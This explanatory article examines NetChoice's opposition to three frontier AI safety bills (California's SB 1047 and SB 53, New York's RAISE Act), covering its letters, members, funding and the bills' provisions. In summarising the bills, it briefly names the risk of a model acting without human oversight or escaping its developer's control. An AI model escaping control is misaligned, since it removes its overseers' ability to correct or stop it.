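# NetChoice and three frontier AI safety bills: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act

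## What NetChoice is and how it opposes state bills

NetChoice is a trade association in Washington, D.C., that internet companies fund to lobby and sue on their behalf. It was founded in March 2001, and its stated aim is to "make the Internet safe for free enterprise and free expression."

In its early years, NetChoice mostly fought state rules that got in the way of selling things online. NetChoice's *About Us* describes work on interstate wine sales and taxes on travel-booking sites, and then a suit against Maine over a law on how minors may use online services. NetChoice won an injunction, a court order that stopped Maine from enforcing the law, and Maine repealed it in 2010. Suits over sales taxes in six states followed, and then suits over Florida's and Texas's laws on how social networks moderate posts. Three more recent state bills were written to regulate the makers of the most powerful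 AI models: California's SB 1047 in 2024, and California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025.

### Members, money and staff

NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in May against Nebraska's attorney general, lists YouTube, TikTok, Meta, Reddit, Snap, Dreamwidth and Nextdoor among its members, and X and Pinterest among the services its members run. As of January 2026, members also included OpenAI, Amazon, Airbnb, Discord, Duolingo, eBay, Etsy, Lyft, Netflix, PayPal and Waymo. Google is a member but Apple is not, according to Biometric Update's *Online safety laws in US face powerful pushback*.

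Only a few of these companies build the kind of model that the three bills cover. Google, OpenAI and Meta plainly do. X shares an owner with xAI, which makes the Grok models. Amazon also trains general-purpose models, and would come under the bills if one of them crossed the computing threshold. Etsy and Lyft would have no duties under a frontier bill, which could affect them only as customers of the companies it covers.

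NetChoice's membership also changes. TikTok joined in 2019, left in May 2024 after reported pressure from a senior congressman's office, and was listed again by the time of the Nebraska suit. A list from 2026 therefore doesn't show who belonged in August 2024, when NetChoice signed a letter against SB 1047.

NetChoice's revenue grew from $1.5 million in 2018 to $14.6 million in 2021 and $34.1 million in 2022, according to ProPublica's *Netchoice*, a digest of the association's tax filings. It fell to $15.3 million in 2023, then rose to $22.6 million in 2024. Nearly all of the revenue is listed as "contributions", which combines members' dues with other gifts, so the filings can't be used to tell how much any one company pays. Salaries and executive pay made up less than 7 percent of NetChoice's $31.6 million in expenses in 2022.

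NetChoice also gives money to other advocacy groups. Issue One's *New tax documents detail how Big Tech underwrites advocacy efforts*, a press release from a campaign group critical of the industry, reports a NetChoice grant of $580,000 in 2024 to Patriot Voices, which opposed a federal children's online safety bill. The Intercept had earlier reported a payment of $450,000 in 2022 to TechFreedom, a think tank that later filed a court brief supporting NetChoice. TechFreedom also co-signed the SB 1047 letter. The payment is a reason not to assume that every signatory to a joint letter is independent, though it doesn't show that NetChoice bought TechFreedom's signature.

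Steve DelBianco is NetChoice's president and chief executive, but the staff one level below him matter more for these bills. Patrick Hedger, the director of policy, signed the request for a veto of the RAISE Act. Zachary Lilly signed NetChoice's letter to California's governor at the end of the 2025 session, and Amy Bos, now vice president of government affairs, handled similar letters in 2024. Paul Taske runs the litigation centre.

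### From testimony to lawsuits

NetChoice usually starts opposing a bill in committee. In March 2026 it submitted testimony against Connecticut's SB 5, a broad bill on AI and social media. Testimony is good evidence of an organisation's position and reasoning, but only on the version of the bill before the committee at the time. Connecticut's senate then reorganised and enlarged SB 5. In May NetChoice wrote to the governor that the changes had not fixed the problems it had pointed out, and asked for a veto.

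In California, committee staff write an analysis of each bill and list the organisations for and against it. Those listed against it are the bill's registered opposition. A listing proves that a group had taken a side by a certain date, but doesn't give its reasons.

NetChoice also writes letters to legislators, which serve much the same purpose as testimony. In 2025 it sent New York lawmakers a letter opposing a bill to put warning labels on generative AI products, arguing that the label rules were vague and the definition of AI was too broad.

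NetChoice's own views are harder to infer from a coalition letter. NetChoice was one of eight signatories of the SB 1047 letter, which shows what all eight were willing to sign, but not who drafted it, which arguments NetChoice cared about most, or whether NetChoice would have written something harsher by itself.

The best single document on NetChoice's opposition to a bill is a veto request, a letter asking a governor to reject a bill that the legislature has passed or is about to pass. When NetChoice sends one alone, the arguments are its own and the bill's text is final or close to it. NetChoice sent such a letter about the RAISE Act. A request that covers several bills is harder to interpret, because a bill's absence could mean that NetChoice approved of it, was indifferent to it or thought the fight was already lost. NetChoice's letter of September 2025 has this problem, because it asked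 for five vetoes and left out SB 53.

Unlike most lobby groups, NetChoice often follows veto requests with lawsuits. LexisNexis' *NetChoice's Leadership of Tech's Legal Fights with States* (2024) calls it the industry's chief litigator and counts ten suits against state laws in a few years, with temporary injunctions in nine. By mid-2025, NetChoice advertised 17 ongoing lawsuits and 530 testimonies across the country.

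NetChoice opposed California's SB 976, a law on children and "addictive" social media feeds, first with a veto request and then with a lawsuit. In *Request for Veto*, Bos (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 5 September that the bill violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Newsom signed it, and NetChoice (2024) sued on 12 November. A governor who receives a veto request from NetChoice therefore has some reason to expect a lawsuit after signing the bill. The threat is limited, though, since a federal appeals court left most of SB 976 standing in September 2025.

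A legal complaint is incomplete evidence of NetChoice's objections to a law. It contains claims a court can hear, mostly constitutional ones, and omits objections about cost or competitiveness that a letter would include. It also doesn't show that NetChoice approves of the provisions it leaves unchallenged, such as the parts of the Nebraska law that require tools for limiting a child's time online, which NetChoice noted it had not challenged. On the three frontier bills, NetChoice has taken no documented action beyond sending letters.

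None of these documents commits every member to NetChoice's position. Hedger's Connecticut letter ends with a disclaimer that NetChoice's views "do not necessarily represent the views of all NetChoice members," and some members disagreed with NetChoice on the federal Kids Online Safety Act. *Blackburn, Blumenthal Announce OpenAI Endorsement of Kids Online Safety Act*, from the Office of Senator Blackburn, records OpenAI's endorsement in 2026. Snap and X had already endorsed the bill, Dataconomy reported, while NetChoice opposed it.

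The sides were less clearly divided on SB 1047. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as NetChoice did, but that Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Musk's company X is a NetChoice member. Courts also distinguish between an association and its members. NetChoice can sue on its members' behalf only if the case doesn't require each of them to take part, and part of its challenge to SB 976 failed under that rule.

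### What a frontier AI safety bill is, and why states wrote them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The three bills identify these models mainly by whether training them took more than 10^26 computing operations. In *SB 53* (2025), staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described them as "the largest and most powerful" AI systems.

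A frontier AI safety bill gives companies that train frontier models duties that apply before anyone has been harmed. Typically, the company must write a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces the model's gravest risks. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) lists cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction among the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act call such events "critical harm", while SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk".

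Unlike the three frontier safety bills, most state AI bills regulate a particular use of AI, such as companion chatbots for children or software that helps employers make decisions about staff, and they apply to many more companies.

States took up AI safety legislation because Congress had passed none, and their politicians said so. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, she spoke of a shared benchmark among leading tech states "as the federal government lags behind," according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill* reports that groups supporting SB 53 argued that regulators had failed to act when social media emerged, and that AI needed guardrails now.

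NetChoice wants the federal government to fill the same gap. In *Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, Hedger (2025) told the White House science office that a "50-state patchwork" of AI laws creates impossible compliance burdens, and praised the idea of one light-touch national framework. "Patchwork" is the industry's usual word for state laws that differ but must all be obeyed. NetChoice asks for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law (a state can preempt its cities' laws in the same way).

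Complying with several regimes at once does burden companies, but Hedger was careless in his filing about which laws make up the patchwork. To show that state AI laws rely on a federal risk-management guide, he quoted a law firm that wrote in September 2024 that SB 1047 "requires" developers to consider that guidance. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 more than a year before the filing.

The bigger difficulty is that until Congress passes a statute, asking a governor to leave the matter to Washington amounts to asking for no frontier AI law. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that called for a uniform federal policy and a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But in July 2026 NetChoice was still urging a federal agency to press Congress for a statute, because nonbinding guidance is no substitute for preemption.

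### How a bill ends in each state

In California, a bill that passes both houses goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it but can't rewrite it. A group asking the governor for a veto therefore can't bargain over the wording, which has to be done while the bill is still in the legislature. If the governor does nothing by the deadline, the bill becomes law without a signature. Newsom had until 12 October 2025 to decide on SB 53.

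New York allows more time for negotiation after a bill passes. The legislature can pass a bill in June and hold it for months before sending it to the governor, whose deadline to act is counted from delivery. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that this gave Hochul until the end of the year to act on the RAISE Act. During those months, the governor can ask for a chapter amendment, a change that she and the legislature agree on as a condition of signing. She signs the bill as passed, and the legislature enacts the change afterwards in a separate bill.

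Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with the wording of California's law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in.

This procedure makes the outcome hard to follow. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that the agreed revisions were not yet in the enacted text when Hochul signed it, so accounts from that winter can describe two different versions of the law under the same name. It also makes a lobbying group's success harder to judge, because a group can fail to get the veto it asked for and still see much of what it disliked removed.

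### Timeline

The dates and votes for SB 1047 come from Bustamante, and the date of the joint letter comes from Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). Daily Journal's *Tech groups press Newsom to veto more AI and social media bills* (2025) dates NetChoice's five-bill letter to the day SB 53 was signed. The date of New York's amending bill comes from *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) by Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that also represents NetChoice in one of its California cases.

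| Date | Bill | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | SB 1047 | Senator Scott Wiener introduces the bill |
| 21 May 2024 | SB 1047 | The Senate passes it, 32 to 1 |
| 15 August 2024 | SB 1047 | Wiener amends it substantially after industry advice |
| 28 August 2024 | SB 1047 | **NetChoice and seven other groups ask Newsom for a veto**; the Assembly passes the bill, 48 to 16, and the Senate then approves the amended text, 30 to 9 |
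| 29 September 2024 | SB 1047 | Newsom vetoes it |
| June 2025 | RAISE Act | New York's legislature passes the bill |
| 17 June 2025 | RAISE Act | **NetChoice asks Hochul for a veto** |
| 29 September 2025 | SB 53 | Newsom signs it; **NetChoice asks Newsom to veto five other bills**, and no NetChoice letter or testimony against SB 53 itself has surfaced |
| 19 December 2025 | RAISE Act | Hochul signs it on the basis of agreed changes |
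| 6 January 2026 | RAISE Act | Legislators introduce the bill containing those changes |
| 1 January 2027 | RAISE Act | The law takes effect |

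## California's SB 1047: the joint letter and the 2024 veto

SB 1047 changed a great deal over the summer of 2024. NetChoice's one documented intervention came on 28 August, the day the Assembly voted, so it is fairest to judge its arguments against the late-August version of the bill.

### The bill in late August 2024

The bill applied to "covered models". Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy from a public archive of AI laws, a model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on new data, became a developer with the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. In June, staff had estimated in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB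 1047* (2024) that the most advanced models of the day used about a tenth of the main computing threshold, so the bill was aimed at the next generation of models.

"Critical harm" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal if a person did the same. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. Harm didn't count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

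Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety framework, which the bill called a "safety and security protocol". The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the framework. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

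Reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law, requires the precautions a sensible person in the same position would take, but not a guarantee of safety. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's framework, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with rivals' frameworks, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive, so a developer could have followed its own framework and still lost.

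Under the bill, the state attorney general would enforce the safety duties. Penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. For a model right at the cost threshold, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. The penalties applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, or property loss or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek a court order without waiting for harm.

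The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers' identities, and provided for CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

### What the August amendments changed

CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) collects the bill's versions and legislative analyses of them. The late-August version was easier on developers than the early-summer one in most but not all respects.

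| Provision | June and early July 2024 | Late August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the safety framework | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No division; a nine-member board approves an existing agency's rules |
| Annual filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement of compliance |
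| Civil penalties | Available for any violation from 2026 | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Fine-tuned models | Computing threshold alone | Computing threshold plus a $10 million cost threshold |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| CalCompute | Consultants to create the cluster | A consortium to plan it, if the state provides money |
| Prices | Developers and cluster operators publish uniform prices | No such rule |

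Some of these changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that supported the bill, thought the changes had weakened it somewhat. Removing the perjury provision and the penalties for harmless violations mattered most to developers, because together those provisions had exposed companies to punishment over paperwork alone.

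### NetChoice's late arrival

NetChoice (2024) signed the letter to Newsom alongside the Bay Area Council, Chamber of Progress, Context Fund, Engine, the R Street Institute, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechFreedom. The eight groups acknowledged that the bill's supporters had accepted several amendments in good faith, but said the amendments did not address the bill's fundamental problem.

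NetChoice does not appear on the lists of registered opponents from the spring and 18 June, or on the much longer list of 2 July. Four of its co-signatories are on the July list: Chamber of Progress, Context Fund, R Street and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Chamber of Progress had also raised its concerns at hearings in both houses.

Groups that joined the debate early could influence the bill's text. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) sent Newsom a separate coalition request on 6 September to veto the bill, but it had been criticising the bill for months. It objected to an exemption for models that a developer could show to be safe before training them, calling this a catch-22 because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed it in June, but this didn't benefit the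 chamber, because every developer of a covered model would now have to comply.

No separate NetChoice letter, testimony or press statement on SB 1047 has surfaced. The joint letter contains neither a First Amendment claim nor a complaint about a patchwork of state laws, both favourite arguments of NetChoice. This may be because it was written to suit eight organisations.

### Development or misuse

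The signatories mainly objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse." They wanted laws that hold bad actors directly responsible, and noted that the legislature had advanced several such bills.

The description is accurate, since the duties started before training. Whether that is a flaw depends on what a misuse law could achieve. Such a law punishes the person who builds the weapon or launches the attack. It does little to deter attackers who expect to die or who live beyond the reach of California's courts, and punishment comes too late for the victims of a mass-casualty attack. When a model causes the damage while acting with little human oversight, there may be no bad actor to punish. The bill treated such damage as a critical harm in its own right.

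NetChoice and its co-signatories backed their objection with a letter from eight of California's members of Congress, who wrote that developers can't completely control what users do or certify certain outcomes. By late August the bill required neither. The members of Congress wrote on 15 August, the day Wiener amended the bill, and their worry about certification fits the earlier text better. Developers even had to report each year on the risk that their own framework would prove insufficient. NetChoice and its co-signatories also described the duty as reasonable care that models "won't create harm", which leaves out that the risk had to be unreasonable and the harm critical. *Guide to SB 1047*, a supporter's account by the blogger thezvi, likewise says that no developer had to prove anything or prevent every harm.

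The committee's own staff made a stronger case for the signatories' position. A developer remained responsible for copies of its model that other people fine-tuned below the computing threshold, even though a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. Staff cited OpenAI's report that changes begin at roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) and compared that figure with the 13 trillion reportedly used to train GPT-4. They doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across so wide a range of modifications.

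The August text didn't clearly settle this problem. Read literally, AGORA's copy counts a fine-tuned model as a "derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the cheap modifications that worried staff. That may have been a drafting error. Either way, the reasonable-care standard would have helped developers, because a court would ask whether their precautions were sensible, not just whether they had worked.

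A veto would not free developers from liability either. In an analysis available from CalMatters, Assembly Judiciary Committee staff wrote that existing injury law already allowed, at least in theory, a claim against a developer whose negligence caused harm. SB 1047 would have added a duty to take precautions beforehand and a public official to enforce it.

### "Entirely theoretical" harms

NetChoice and the other groups wrote that the harms the bill addressed were "entirely theoretical", since nobody had misused a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) to cause a mass-casualty event. Supporters did not dispute this, and Wiener himself had told the Judiciary Committee that existing models weren't capable of the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent.

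Judiciary staff tried to find precedents anyway, but the ones they cited were poor. The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and a stock market crash in 2010 both happened years before anyone had built a frontier model. Privacy committee staff had a better reply. They quoted the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which argued that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm. That argument doesn't show that the harm is likely, but it does show why the absence of a past catastrophe can't settle whether to take precautions against a first one.

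The letter's only scientific evidence on the point was a sentence from a ScienceDaily research summary, saying that models like ChatGPT "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and so pose no existential threat. The summary was of *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, a paper by Sheng Lu, Iryna Gurevych and colleagues at universities in Darmstadt and Bath. They examined whether the abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models are really new, and concluded that these come mostly from models' capacity to follow examples in a prompt, along with memory and knowledge of language.

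The study tested models from the GPT, T5, Falcon and LLaMA families, the largest being the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/300 of SB 1047's threshold, so the bill would have covered none of the models tested. The study also addressed a different question, whether models learn anything by themselves. A model that never does could still give useful instructions to someone who wants to make a weapon.

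Developers' later findings make the confidence expressed in the letter look premature. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In July OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence of the danger. In November Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out much of a hacking campaign against about thirty organisations.

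The two biological findings were precautionary judgements, and the hacking campaign was espionage. None of the three was a mass-casualty event, so the signatories' narrow factual claim still holds. Their broader suggestion that such misuse was too remote to plan for is weaker, because the companies building the models were planning for it within a year.

The signatories contrasted these theoretical harms with damage to California's economy that they called "all too real," although that damage was also a forecast because the bill had not taken effect.

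### The cloud-price threshold

The most technical complaint concerned the bill's $100 million test, which measured cost by the "average market prices of cloud compute". The signatories pointed out that large customers negotiate private prices and discounts. They argued that this would make an average difficult or impossible to determine, "leaving developers subject to regulatory whim."

The signatories were right that no public list gives the true average price of computing. A company with a good discount might spend $90 million on computing that would cost $110 million at typical prices, and the bill would cover it. But they left out part of the definition, which in AGORA's copy includes the words "as reasonably assessed by the developer". The developer would make the first estimate, which only had to be reasonable.

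The letter also conflated two separate thresholds. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could revise the amount of computing that made a model "covered", after considering the evidence on dangerous models, federal thresholds and outside comments. It could not change the $100 million cost threshold, apart from the adjustment for inflation. A model had to meet both thresholds to be covered, so the cost threshold could only exempt models. Deleting it would have removed the uncertainty about prices, but it would also have brought more developers under the bill.

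The signatories' objection had more force against the bill's penalties, but they did not raise it there. The bill also calculated penalties from average cloud prices, without considering the developer's own assessment. A company facing a fine of up to 30 percent of the resulting figure would have had good reason to dispute it.

### Europe and the Californian economy

NetChoice and its allies warned that California would be following Europe, whose technology sector they said had been held back by "innovation-chilling" policies. They noted that an EU official, Gerard de Graaf, had called SB 1047 essential to aligning California's AI policy with Europe's. They added that some of the bill's mandates went further than the EU AI Act, but didn't name any.

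SB 1047 had a narrower scope than the EU's rules. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the EU's comparable threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. SB 1047 may still have been stricter towards the few companies it covered, for example by requiring a shutdown capability. But the letter gives no evidence that rules for models costing over $100 million would have the same effect on California that it attributes to a long run of broader policies in Europe. In response to the economic argument, Wiener said that most AI startups, and everyone who only built applications, would have no new duties.

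The letter cites a web page by Context Fund, one of its eight signatories, for its claim that many Californian technologists and academics opposed the bill. Technologists did oppose the bill, and the July list includes dozens of startups, but the web page is not independent support for the letter's claim.

Finally, the signatories complained, fairly, that CalCompute had shrunk to a feasibility study and might never exist. The final text provided only for a plan, and only if the legislature funded it. The amendments had therefore cut back the part of the bill that at least one signatory liked, since Chamber of Progress had praised CalCompute in the spring while opposing the rest.

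### Open source

Open-source models were central to the wider fight over SB 1047, yet the letter refers only to "competition and openness". Open-source developers publish their models for anyone to download, run and modify, and afterwards can't switch off the copies or see what people do with them.

Y Combinator, a startup investor that also opposed the bill, wrote to the Judiciary Committee on behalf of dozens of AI companies that a mandatory "kill switch" could amount to a ban on open-source development. The California Chamber of Commerce, another opponent, added that developers might be liable for later uses they had no control over. The joint letter quotes eight members of Congress who made a general point about controlling users. That point applies most strongly to open-source models, because a company that runs its model on its own servers can at least suspend an account.

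Legislators answered the kill-switch objection in stages. The June amendments let developers build the shutdown capability into the hardware and excluded modified copies outside the developer's control. The August text limited the duty to models and copies that the developer controlled, so from then on it was wrong to claim that SB 1047 required a kill switch in every downloaded model. Both versions reserved a seat on the new board for someone from the open-source community.

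The liability objection still applied, because a developer had to take reasonable care over a model's risks before publishing it and could never recall the copies afterward. A cautious company might have kept its model private for that reason. While Newsom considered the bill, the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, maintained that it placed undue burdens on open source and would leave startups more dependent on proprietary systems. Supporters could reply that a developer shouldn't publish a model that is too dangerous to release safely. The disagreement was over how often a court would later judge a useful model to have been too dangerous to release.

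### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His reasons overlap with the joint letter's, but he rejected one of its main claims outright.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill used computing power and cost to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". The joint letter's signatories had objected to the same threshold because they thought developers couldn't measure it. Newsom's objection suggests covering more models, which a trade association of internet companies would probably not want.

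Newsom and the letter's signatories were closer on whether regulation should depend on how people use AI. Newsom complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even basic functions of a large model. Like the signatories, he preferred rules aimed at particular dangers, and he said he had signed more than a dozen such bills in the previous month. He also shared their concern for innovation, noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

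Newsom disagreed with the joint letter's signers and others "who say there's no problem here to solve". "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe," he wrote. He said that the state must adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress failed to act. He didn't mention Europe, cloud prices or CalCompute.

Newsom wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology, but the bill already let the agency update the computing threshold every year. His criticism applies better to the $100 million floor, which only the legislature could lower and which would have excluded a cheap but dangerous model. Another supporter, thezvi, replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the "safeguards and policies" in question mostly meant having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

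Newsom's veto message gives no sign that the joint letter changed his mind. He had heard from many lobby groups and named none of them. His repeated demand for "empirical" evidence is closer to the language of Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from San Jose who had written letters about the bill that summer. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she repeated her view that AI rules should rest on empirical data. She also wanted to leave the matter to the federal government, which Newsom did not propose. He convened an expert working group on frontier models, and Wiener drew on its recommendations for his next bill, SB 53.

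## California's SB 53: a narrower bill and a thin NetChoice record

The working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 published its final report in June 2025. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

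### A bill built on disclosure

The group drew a comparison with the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking caused lung cancer. AI companies know the most about what their models can do, so the group wanted policymakers and outside experts to have that information too. It also recommended incident reporting, broader whistleblower protection and independent third-party evaluation.

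The Senate had passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 to 0 before the report came out. Wiener's office then changed the bill to follow the report more closely, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to test their models and write safety protocols, and Wiener's office presented the bill as a way to turn those promises into law.

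### What the law requires

The law has two tiers. Anyone who uses more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

The duties concern "catastrophic risk". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

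SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects the model from theft. The law doesn't set a required level of safety, but the company must follow its own framework, so a promise to run a particular test becomes a legal duty.

Developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Smaller developers need only give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

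Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law protects employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a violation. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, when a large developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework.

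### The cuts before passage

The committee strengthened the bill at a hearing on 16 July, but amendments in early September removed much of what it had added. The table compares the July version with the final one.

| Provision | July 2025 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million for the fuller duties |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, for repeated knowing violations that create a grave risk | $1 million per violation |
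| Unknowing violations that create no grave risk | Up to $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first one | No separate limit and no right to correct |
| Changes to who is covered | Attorney general makes regulations | Department of Technology advises the legislature |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries |
| Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
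| Whistleblower protection | Includes contractors | Employees only |

The loss of audits matters most, because without an auditor the state depends on whistleblowers and the companies' own reports to learn that a developer has ignored its framework. In its July analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared self-assessment to students grading their own exams.

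The penalty change didn't favour developers in every case. Under the July version, a company that accidentally published a report late faced a fine of at most $10,000, and could avoid the fine for a first violation by publishing within 30 days of a warning. The final law has a much lower maximum for the worst conduct, but no special limit for small mistakes.

Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led group that sponsored the bill, told the committee on 11 September that the last amendments came from negotiations with Newsom's administration and other interested parties. The committee then approved the bill 12 to 1, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The Senate gave final approval 29 to 8 on 13 September, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

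### NetChoice's objection, sent to Washington

NetChoice wasn't among the nine groups on the committee's September list of registered opposition, which included those that would have accepted an amended bill. It wasn't on the July list either, and nobody spoke for it at the September hearing. There is no known letter from NetChoice to Newsom or the legislature about SB 53.

NetChoice did oppose the bill in a filing to the federal government. The Justice Department had asked for examples of state laws that burden interstate commerce. *Department of Justice Request for Information on State Laws* (Bos, 2025), filed on 15 September while SB 53 awaited Newsom's signature, listed the bill among the "most problematic" state AI laws.

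Bos conceded that SB 53 looked milder than earlier legislation, but wrote that it "abandons harm prevention" for a bureaucratic "show your work" approach. Bos objected that the bill penalized paperwork failures instead of actual damage, so one misfiled report could bring fines, injunctions and "operational shutdowns" even if no AI system had hurt anyone.

The point about fines is correct, since the attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone suffered harm. But "paperwork" is too narrow, because the law also covers failures of safety practice, such as promising to test a model for help with bioweapons and then skipping the test. The claim about shutdowns has less support. The committee's account of enforcement describes civil penalties and mentions no power to shut down a model or a company. The July text provided for injunctions, but in employees' lawsuits over retaliation.

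It is also unclear what kind of penalty NetChoice would have accepted. The final version of SB 1047 tied civil penalties to harm or an imminent threat, and NetChoice asked Newsom to veto that bill too.

In a more basic error, Bos's filing mistakenly described New York's RAISE Act as a law about bias in hiring software and used this supposed difference from SB 53 as evidence of a patchwork. Bos could have cited a real difference in reporting deadlines, since New York's bill gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and California's gave them 15 days.

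Bos wanted a federal moratorium on new state AI laws while Washington wrote national standards. In October, Hedger suggested a more modest step to the White House science office: revising the federal risk-management guide that some state laws mention, to reduce the differences between those laws until Congress acted. A revision might affect SB 53 slightly, because the bill requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national standards into their frameworks.

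### The veto request that left out SB 53

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Lilly (2025), in *One Big Beautiful Veto Request*, asked him to reject five other bills:

- AB 56, on warning labels for social media
- AB 1043, on age signals from app stores
- SB 771, on platforms' liability for content that aids hate crimes
- AB 1064, on companion chatbots for children
- SB 7, on automated decisions in the workplace

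In the letter, Lilly reminded Newsom that he had vetoed SB 1047, calling it a "burdensome bill" that would have undermined California's competitiveness. Lilly described AB 1064 and SB 7 as "more of the same" but didn't mention SB 53, although it was SB 1047's direct successor.

Newsom signed AB 56 and AB 1043, which NetChoice criticized in *Gov. Newsom Slaps a Warning Label, New ID Checks on Free Speech*. He vetoed AB 1064, saying its restrictions could amount to "a total ban" on minors' use of AI, according to the Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules*. Lilly had similarly argued that companies would withdraw their products for children.

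Absence from a California list doesn't prove consent. NetChoice was missing from the committee's list on 11 September but attacked the bill in the Justice Department filing four days later. Companies can also lobby without taking a public position. Google registered to lobby on 17 California bills in 2025 but publicly stated its position on only one, according to The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025). On SB 53, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that tech companies were "quietly pushing back". California's lobbying disclosures could yet show NetChoice activity that the committee's lists miss.

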